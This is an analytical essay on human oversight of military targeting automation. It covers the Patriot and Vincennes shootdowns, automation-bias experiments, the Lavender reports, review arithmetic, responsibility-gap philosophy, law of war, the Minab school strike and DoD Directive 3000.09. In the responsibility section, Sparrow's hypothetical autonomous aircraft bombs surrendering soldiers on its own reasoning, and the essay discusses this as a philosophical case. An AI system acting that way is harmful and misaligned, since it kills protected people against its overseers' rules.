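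Another Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot. Hawley and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory investigated the origins of the two shootdowns. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already revealed problems with how the system classified aircraft and missiles. Developers had not fully addressed these problems in later software, and operator training did not cover them. The Army's board of inquiry criticised that training as rote drills. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, though Hawley cautions against blaming the operators too much.

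Trusting the software was especially dangerous in this setting because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection, against some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would classify friendly aircraft correctly 99.98 per cent of the time but still report about nine false missiles, as many as there were real ones. An operator who believed every alarm would be wrong about half the time. US Patriot units actually made 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

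The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because batteries engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage or loss of life. It found that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but fitted this war poorly, and it recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That control would be of little use to a crew that had only drilled routines. Hawley's team therefore also called for more expert crews, and the board wanted training on confusing scenarios with surprises.

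### The airliner that USS Vincennes took for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the aircraft 9 miles away and killed 290 people.

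The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly. Rear Admiral Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* that his team found the crew had misinterpreted the computer's data on altitude, speed and bearing. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at fighter speed, possibly to attack.

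The crew were under severe stress because of the surface battle. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. On that account, Rogers fired when he did not get proof that the aircraft was harmless. Accurate altitude readings might have supplied some of that proof.

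Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer. The inquiry's findings, as the press reported them, support only the narrower claim that the measurements were right and frightened people misread them. That could have happened without anyone on board distrusting the computer. The crew relied too little on Aegis only in the sense that its correct data did not determine what they believed.

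In both accidents people decided to fire, so each weapon had a human in the loop. The obvious lesson from either accident would have been bad for the other crew. Training sailors to trust their displays might have saved the airliner, but Patriot crews had received much the same training before they shot down the Tornado.

### Experiments on advice from machines

Accident inquiries cover only the cases that ended badly, so they cannot show how often people rely on machines too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment that tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as wing shape. An adviser, either an AI algorithm or a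 human analyst, then usually recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that beginners avoid the machine, people who know slightly more become overconfident and rely on it too heavily, and experts judge it better.

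However, the curve counts every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so it measures reliance, not error. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are close to guessing have good reason to take advice. The expert end of the curve depends on few people, since three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

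In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could reveal the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the young civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

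The cadets therefore made about half as many such errors. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. AI became much more familiar in the three years between the two surveys. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been the more diligent ones.

The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, at 8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent, while the description made little difference to the civilians. The researchers regard this as well-judged trust, which is fair, because testing ought to matter. But the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, and the cadets could not have known that. An officer in a real unit would also depend on what others said about the testing.

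Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues treat as algorithm aversion. That figure may be too high, because it may include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The paper reports 516 trials for the cadets, which is roughly the number of easier rounds in which 236 cadets would have received any AI advice.

The Australian Army study tested a decision closer to combat. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked officer cadets to play a gunner covering a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away with a remotely operated weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared and produced a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. The cadet clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. Some clips had no label, and the rest had a correct or incorrect label of the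 kind that image-recognition software produces.

The first round had 54 participants, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the footage was clear enough to judge without labels, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 cadets. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect. Many of the cadets in the blurred round said the labels had influenced them, though their shooting did not reflect this.

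The object the stranger carried mattered far more. In one set of clear clips, replacing a rifle with an oddly shaped camera cut the estimated chance of a correct decision from 94 to 32 per cent, meaning that cadets often shot a person holding a camera. Reliable labels could have been very useful there, but the cadets had little reason to trust the software's labels, which the experiment's design made wrong about as often as right. Many reported that they stopped believing the software after its first mistake.

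The researchers conclude that both the worry and the optimism about such software may be premature. But their samples were small, particularly in the blurred round, so they could have missed a moderate effect from the labels.

### How far the results carry over to combat

These experiments resemble military work in some ways. A Patriot operator also has to classify an object quickly while a machine offers an answer, and the West Point result suggests that people who train for such decisions may handle them differently from the public. But the participants could see the aircraft or the stranger for themselves, so they had information independent of the adviser, whereas the Patriot crew saw a symbol on a screen.

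Both research teams also made the machine err far more often than any armed force would tolerate, which keeps people suspicious. An officer whose software is wrong once in 200 cases has much less reason to stay alert, so the experiments may understate automation bias in military use. The aircraft study also could not measure errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they had a chance to switch.

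No participant faced danger, a long shift or the prospect of having killed someone. Higher stakes might make officers more careful, or stress might overwhelm them as it did on the Vincennes. The military participants were nearly all beginners, and only four of the 81 Australians had combat experience. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid- or late-career officers. The findings are therefore better evidence of how young people weigh conflicting advice than of how many errors an experienced targeting team would catch in war.

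### The reports about Lavender

The most widely discussed claim about human review in a real war concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The sources said that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, although the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

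The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the criteria in international law and the military's own directives.

Kahn and colleagues mention the dispute only in a footnote, where they say that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. If they are right, the most important human decision came before any individual review, when commanders set the confidence threshold. Both accounts could be partly true, since a force could set a low threshold and also check each name quickly. To settle the matter, outsiders would need logs showing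 how long reviewers took and how many names they rejected.

### The arithmetic of review

An error rate of 10 per cent is useful for working out what a review can achieve, whether or not it was the true rate in Gaza. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers mistakenly reject 2 per cent of the 900 good nominations, they approve the other 882. The share of approved targets that are wrong then depends on how many of the 100 errors the reviewers catch.

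| Errors caught | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 982 | 10.2% |
| 20% | 80 | 962 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 50 | 932 | 5.4% |
| 80% | 20 | 902 | 2.2% |

A person has approved every target in all four rows, but approval is a safeguard only to the extent that reviewers find errors. Reviewers who catch no errors make the list slightly worse, because they reject some good targets. Reviewers who catch a fifth of the errors reduce the share of wrong targets by less than two percentage points.

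Suspicion alone does not help much either. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors but reject half of the good nominations, 20 wrong targets still get through, and the force loses 450 valid ones. A second reviewer helps if the two work independently: two people who each catch 20 per cent of the errors would together catch 36 per cent, leaving 64 wrong targets instead of 80. If both rely on the same screen, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second review may add almost nothing.

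Speed can undo the benefit of a good review. A hypothetical staff that nominates 100 targets a day, 10 of them wrong, and catches 80 per cent of the errors would approve two wrong targets a day. If software raised nominations to 1,000 a day with the same error rate, and the hurried staff caught only 20 per cent of the errors, it would approve 80 wrong targets a day. That is a fortyfold increase from ten times as many nominations.

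The same arithmetic supports those who favour wider delegation. If better software got only 2 per cent of nominations wrong, reviewers who caught a fifth of the errors would leave 1.6 per cent of approved targets wrong, a smaller share than careful reviewers leave with the worse software. Improving the machine may save more lives than improving the review, provided that the error rate measured in testing also holds in the actual war, which was not the case for the Patriot's criteria in 2003.

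A commander cannot tell from a record of approvals what share of errors reviewers caught, and the number of rejections is not much more informative. In the 20 per cent case, reviewers reject 38 nominations, 20 of which are real errors. Someone who rejected 38 at random would catch about four. To tell these reviewers apart, commanders could plant nominations they know to be wrong, with a safeguard against anyone acting on them, and count how many are rejected.

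## Who answers when a delegated decision goes wrong

However carefully people review a machine's proposals, some wrong targets will get through. The victims' relatives, the courts and the armed force itself then have to work out who is responsible. When a soldier shoots a civilian, they start with the soldier, but some philosophers argue that there may be nobody they can fairly blame when a machine has picked the target. These philosophers say that would be a reason not to use such machines at all.

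### The argument for a responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's paper *The responsibility gap* (2004). People have traditionally held the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this is fair only while those people can, at least in principle, predict the machine's behaviour. A neural network forms its rules from examples, and if it keeps learning in use, the rules keep changing. Its maker and operator can then no longer predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. Matthias thought society would have to live with the gap, because giving up learning machines was not realistic.

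The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but they do not justify it. A court could try a human pilot for the same act as a war crime. Sparrow's argument that nobody can answer for the aircraft runs roughly as follows:

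1. A force fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers cannot fairly answer for the attack on the column. They built a machine to make its own choices, and they may have warned the buyer that it would sometimes choose badly.
3. The commander cannot either, because the order influenced the aircraft's choice of target without determining it.
4. The aircraft cannot, because a responsible agent must be open to punishment, and nothing people do to a machine makes it suffer.
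5. There are no other candidates.

Sparrow concludes that deploying such a weapon would be unethical.

Sparrow's argument treats the aircraft as enough of an agent to excuse the people around it, but not enough of one to be guilty itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, contends that the case against autonomous weapons rests on an incoherent assumption. A critic could object that if the aircraft really chose to kill the soldiers, it is odd to say that it bears no responsibility, and if it only carried out its program, the choice belonged to the people who programmed, trained or launched it. Sparrow answers that an agent can fall between the two. He compares the aircraft to child soldiers, whose commander does not determine what they do and who are not fully responsible either.

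No weapon in service is known to have reasons of the kind Sparrow imagined. The Harpy, for example, attacks anything that emits the right radar signal. Matthias's point about prediction covers more of today's equipment, although it applies less strongly if a force freezes the software before deployment so that the weapon stops learning. Frozen software can still behave unexpectedly in surroundings where its developers never tested it.

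### Whether the gap can be closed

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He argues that being in command can give them enough control to be responsible. The officer who launched Sparrow's aircraft could have kept it on the ground, and the soldiers in the column would have lived. An officer who sends a badly trained platoon into a crowded town does not choose whom it shoots either, but few people would excuse the officer for that reason.

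If commanders answer for the risks they accept, it matters how large the risk looked at the time. If testers had found that the aircraft ignored a surrender one time in 20, launching it near demoralised enemy troops would be reckless. If they had found no such failure in 10,000 trials, the launch might have been reasonable, and the commander would have a good defence. Some philosophers accept that nobody may be at fault in such a case. Similarly, engineers build bridges to a standard that allows a very small chance of collapse, and if everyone has met the standard, a collapse may be nobody's fault, though the people who set the standard are responsible for that choice. This is an unsatisfying answer for the families of the men in the column, who would have had a trial if a pilot had dropped the bombs.

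Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but argue that he has not ruled out every candidate. A person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. A defence minister who signed such an undertaking would at least have to explain an attack that went wrong, and perhaps resign. But volunteering to take the blame does not make someone guilty, and no criminal court could convict the minister just for signing.

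Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven treat the gap as a design fault. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. Sparrow's aircraft fails the tracking condition because the surrender should have stopped the attack but did not. On this account, the premises about designers and commanders are true only of badly designed arrangements.

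A force can use the two conditions to decide what to build, but they do not help once it has deployed a weapon that does not meet them. They also do not specify how much a person must understand. An officer may know the weapon's general limits thoroughly and still have no way to foresee a particular attack.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later divided the problem into four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the machine's behaviour to those it harmed, no official who can account for it to the public, or nobody who feels a duty to prevent the harm. The minister with the blank cheque might help with public accountability but leave the other three gaps unchanged.

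Other writers look for responsibility across the system's whole life rather than in a single culprit. Officials write its requirements, engineers choose its training data, testers report its failures, and a senior officer accepts it into service. Later, instructors train the crews, a commander sets the operating limits, and someone decides whether to keep using it after an accident. On this view, Sparrow is wrong that nobody else could be held responsible. Some philosophers go further and say that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. But each person's share may be too small to justify any sanction. Few courts would punish a tester who described a fault unclearly or an instructor who skipped a slide, even if both contributed to a death. Spreading responsibility works only if the force assigns each duty to a named post before an accident, so that an investigator can check who failed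 to carry it out.

### The operator as crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. She compared the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

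One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but automation had also given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them just when their speed readings had become unreliable.

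An operator supervising air defence inside an automatic zone is in a similar position. In the example of the thirty drones, the operator has less than two seconds for each one the system engages. If one turns out to be a friendly aircraft, a log may accurately show that the operator had a stop button and did not press it, but give a false impression of how much the operator could have done. Automation bias adds to the problem, because an operator who accepts a bad recommendation has formally made the decision.

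Inquiries sometimes clear the operators. The British board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had complied with its rules of engagement, and the Pentagon cleared the crew of the USS Vincennes. Armed forces have reasons to protect their people, as well as their equipment, from criticism. An inquiry may therefore put too much blame on the nearest operator or blame nobody at all. Investigators can guard against both by asking whether each person in the chain had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm.

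### If machines made fewer mistakes

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target, and it does not shoot out of fear or revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

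Suppose that human crews wrongly killed 100 civilians in a campaign and that machines would have killed 60. A force that rejected the machines to preserve accountability would be accepting 40 more deaths so that someone could be held responsible. Most people would find that hard to defend to those 40 civilians. This argument attacks Sparrow's first premise by treating accountability as one good among others, which saving enough lives can outweigh.

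Critics can reply that accountability and accuracy are connected. Armed forces find out about their errors partly because someone has to explain them, so a force that stops asking for explanations may lose the accuracy it was counting on. Any reduction in wrongful killings also depends on how often the force attacks. If machines caused 60 wrongful killings in the same number of strikes as human crews, but were so cheap that commanders ordered twice as many strikes, they would cause 120, more than the crews did.

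Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if their performance figures were perfect. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes that the ethical case for letting machines select targets in restricted settings is stronger than critics had allowed, but still objects that killing by machine fails to show enemy soldiers the respect they are due. A response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the difference between these weapons and accepted ones is illusory. A gunner who shells a position beyond the horizon never sees the people he kills, and it is hard to say how killing them with a shell shows more respect than killing them with an autonomous drone.

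Arkin's argument is a good one against always putting accountability first. It is incomplete as a case for deploying a particular weapon, because armed forces have published no comparison of wrongful deaths with and without such weapons under similar conditions. Arkin also sought to preserve accountability by including in his design a "responsibility advisor", software that would make operators explicitly accept responsibility before a mission. A force with a more accurate weapon could still name the people who must answer for its use.

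### An ambulance inside the approved zone

A hypothetical case shows what current law can do. A battalion commander approves a zone four kilometres square in which drones may attack armoured vehicles for 90 minutes. An operator launches one. Forty minutes later, it classifies an ambulance displaying a red crescent as an armoured personnel carrier and destroys it, killing the driver, a medic and a patient. The drone has stayed within its area and time limits and attacked what its software labelled a permitted target. Testers had noted that the software sometimes confused box-shaped vans with personnel carriers at dusk, and the manufacturer had mentioned this in an appendix to the manual.

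**The operator.** The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally attack medical vehicles that display the protective emblem. Under Article 30, a prosecutor must normally prove intent and knowledge. The operator meant to destroy armoured vehicles, and an honest mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the intent was missing. ICC judges have generally required that the accused was virtually certain of the result, so recklessness is not enough. Other courts set a lower standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, for example, accepted recklessness in its judgment on attacks against civilians in Sarajevo. The operator's position would be much worse if the drone had sent back video showing the red crescent for 20 seconds and the operator had not used a working abort button.

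The commander might be guilty directly, for approving the attack, but again the prosecutor would have to prove knowledge. Suppose the commander had read the appendix and knew that a drone had a 2 per cent chance of mistakenly striking an ambulance each time it met one. A single encounter would very probably end safely, but over 200 encounters the chance of at least one strike would be about 98 per cent. A commander who ordered the whole campaign could therefore be nearly certain that some ambulance would be hit without being nearly certain about any particular one, and it is unsettled whether that is enough to count as knowledge.

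Article 28 of the Statute makes commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the crimes result from a failure to control those forces. The commander must also have known about the crimes, or should have known, and not taken all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have them punished. Article 28 does not apply in the ambulance case because the operator committed no crime and a drone cannot form the intent to commit one. If the operator did see the red crescent and let the attack continue, Article 28 could apply to a commander who ignored earlier reports of the same conduct. That commander might still be acquitted. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what he could do as a remote commander.

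A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, so the claimant must prove a breach of the law but does not have to find a guilty individual. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) sets out the main rule, which requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The state would argue that its planners had checked that morning's satellite images and found no hospital in the zone. The claimant might answer that the images showed a road to a field clinic, and that excluding the road would have taken a minute.

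A state that has broken the law owes full reparation, but few courts can order it to pay. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and foreign states are generally immune in national courts for the acts of their armed forces, so payment often depends on diplomacy. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability.

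To hold the manufacturer liable in a US court, the relatives would have to show that the drone's design was defective or the warning inadequate, and that this caused the deaths. The company has a strong defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court decision about a marine who drowned in a helicopter. A contractor is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. The sentence in the appendix might therefore protect the manufacturer.

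Relatives of people killed in combat have difficulty suing, even when the attack was a mistake. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, victims' families sued both the US government and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis system. An appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It reasoned that armed forces in wartime owe no duty of reasonable care to people they target with authorised force, including those they attack by mistake. American courts have disagreed about how far such protection extends to contractors.

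**Military discipline** is the easiest route to a penalty. A US court martial can convict someone of dereliction of duty for simple negligence, and a senior officer can reprimand or remove a subordinate without a trial. In 2015 a US gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people administratively but prosecuted nobody, having concluded that the personnel involved did not know they were attacking a hospital.

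Whether anyone is held accountable can also depend on the type of inquiry. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March 2026, an Army investigation recommended no disciplinary action. But an official said that it had looked only at the facts of the attack, and that identifying misconduct would have required a different kind of inquiry, according to IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*.

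All of these routes depend on records, and the force or its contractor holds nearly all of them.

| What someone must prove | Records that would help | How the proof can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The operator recognised the ambulance and could have stopped the attack. | Time-stamped video, a recording of the operator's screen, the status of the radio link. | The force kept the drone's label for the target but not the picture. |
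| The commander knew about the confusion with vans. | Test reports, briefing notes, reports of earlier strikes, the order that set the zone. | The warning existed but never reached the commander. |
| The state left out a feasible check. | Dated imagery, the no-strike list as it stood that day, notes of the legal review. | The state withholds the file as secret, or someone has since updated the database. |
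| The product was defective, or the warning inadequate. | The exact software version, training data, specifications, letters about known faults. | The company has replaced the software and cannot reproduce the error. |
| Someone neglected a duty. | Written job descriptions, standing orders, training records. | No order gave the duty to anyone. |

An attack drone destroys its memory when it hits the target, so it has to transmit its records first. Militaries buy autonomous drones because of jamming, but jamming also blocks these transmissions. A military that expects to lose the link can still preserve the software version, the operating limits and the last data it received from the drone.

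### What is known about the strike on Minab

Tomahawk missiles hit the primary school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war. Airwars (2026), a group that identifies civilian victims by name, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children. Some early Iranian figures were higher. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports that the Pentagon began a full investigation in March and had not released its conclusions by late November.

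Most of what the public knows about the investigation comes from unnamed officials involved in it, who spoke to Bloomberg for an article the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said the school's site had once belonged to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound and that a US database still classified it as a Guard facility. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. At least one US analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting.

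According to press reports that Human Rights Watch cites, officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2017 and 2018, unless the officials' images were older than reported or nobody examined them closely.

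The order to hit Iran with overwhelming force left little time to catch the error. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with the Maven software they did much of this work in minutes. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the error.

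No published finding shows that AI chose the school or mistook it for a base. According to the officials, the site had been misclassified for years when someone entered it into Maven along with other possible targets. It then became a recommended target for the first day, but their account does not establish whether this was due to the software's ranking or the staff's judgment. The Free Press Journal's heading that AI played a "central role in target selection" therefore overstates the evidence.

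The officials did criticise some personnel at Central Command for relying too much on the software and expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they did. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contract promises. If so, perhaps nobody was responsible for a check that officers believed the software was making. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and this function has reportedly caught some anomalies.

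A UN fact-finding mission gave a different account of why the school became a target. It reported in September that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. It also concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", citing survivors who said that it was struck twice, according to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission relied partly on media reports. Its findings are not legally binding, and the State Department rejected them, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite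 possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

An old database entry and a new report about a commander could both have contributed to the attack, but they would implicate different people. To convict an individual of a reckless attack, a prosecutor would have to show what that person knew. The analyst's note from 2019 would be powerful evidence against a targeting officer who had read it. If the note stayed in the separate system, it is better evidence of fault in the organisation that kept two sets of records. The ICC is unlikely to decide the matter because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Iran would have to accept the court's jurisdiction, or the UN Security Council would have to refer the matter to it.

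The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion, and a Senate draft also seeks its release. In late November, a Tehran court held the first hearing in a civil case that the victims' families brought against the United States, which has not acknowledged carrying out the attack.

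## The rules that now limit delegation

Inquiries like the one into Minab begin after people have died, but rules can prevent some errors by setting in advance what a machine may decide and who must approve it for service. The United States has some of the most detailed published rules for autonomous weapons, while Britain and NATO rely on broader principles. Governments have argued for 13 years about whether the world also needs a treaty.

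### The US directive, step by step

The U.S. Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or specify when the judgment must be made. A commander may exercise it before launch by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and the weapon may then attack without anyone approving the particular target.

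An official responsible for a new weapon would work through the directive roughly as follows:

1. **Check that the directive applies.** It leaves out cyber tools, unarmed craft, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.
2. **Look for an exemption from senior review.** Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode intended for autonomous use. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed uncrewed craft, provided that they engage only objects. The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment, which could include some jammers. The programme must record in writing why its weapon is exempt.
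3. **Pass a first review before formal development.** Two under secretaries, for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also want a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
4. **Pass a second review before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. The reviewers now need demonstrations where plans were enough before, including proof that trained operators can understand the displays and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
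5. **Go back to step 3 after a substantial change.** The change may be in the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures.

The word "substantial" will matter more as software changes faster. A company might retrain a drone's recognition software every two weeks, with each update too small to need a new review. After a year, the drone could behave very differently from the one the reviewers approved. The directive requires testers to check that changes have not weakened critical safety features, but it has no rule for adding up small changes.

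The first exemption depends on intended use. A drone like Anduril's Altius, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, needs no senior review if the Pentagon fields it only for targets that an operator has selected. Commanders may not later use or modify such a weapon outside its exemption without first getting senior approval. In a war, however, that ban and a software setting might be all that prevents its use against targets that no operator has selected.

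### The waiver, and what the directive permits

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews if one of the officials who conduct them asks. The weapon must still meet the directive's separate requirements for human judgment and testing, but the senior officials do not check whether it does.

U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days after issuing each waiver. The secretary must tell them what the weapon is, why it needed a waiver and how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified, though details can go in a classified annex. The requirement does not let Congress block a waiver, and the weapon may have been in combat for a month before Congress learns of the waiver.

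Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, ran the Pentagon office that oversaw the 2023 revision. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," he told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). Even a weapon that targets individual people could enter service if the reviewers approved it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject, some US defence leaders think the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

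Horowitz added that the policy does not cover laboratory work, pre-prototypes or field experiments, as Breaking Defense reported. The directive's definition of fielding likewise excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The exclusion is sensible, since reviewers need evidence from such work, but when a force tries out a new drone close to the front, whether the policy applies depends largely on whether the trial counts as an experiment.

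### What changed in 2026

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April covers how the armed forces choose what to hit, so it is relevant to software like Maven as well as to weapons. A passage in its new chapter on the future of targeting anticipates that AI will initiate actions while people monitor, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The passage does not authorise any particular system. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

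The Joint Staff said the revision drew on exercises and wargames over several years and put more emphasis on reducing civilian harm. The revised edition is not classified, but the newest one available to the public dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot easily check this. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That describes present practice, but the directive would allow the department to field a system that does so if it had passed the reviews.

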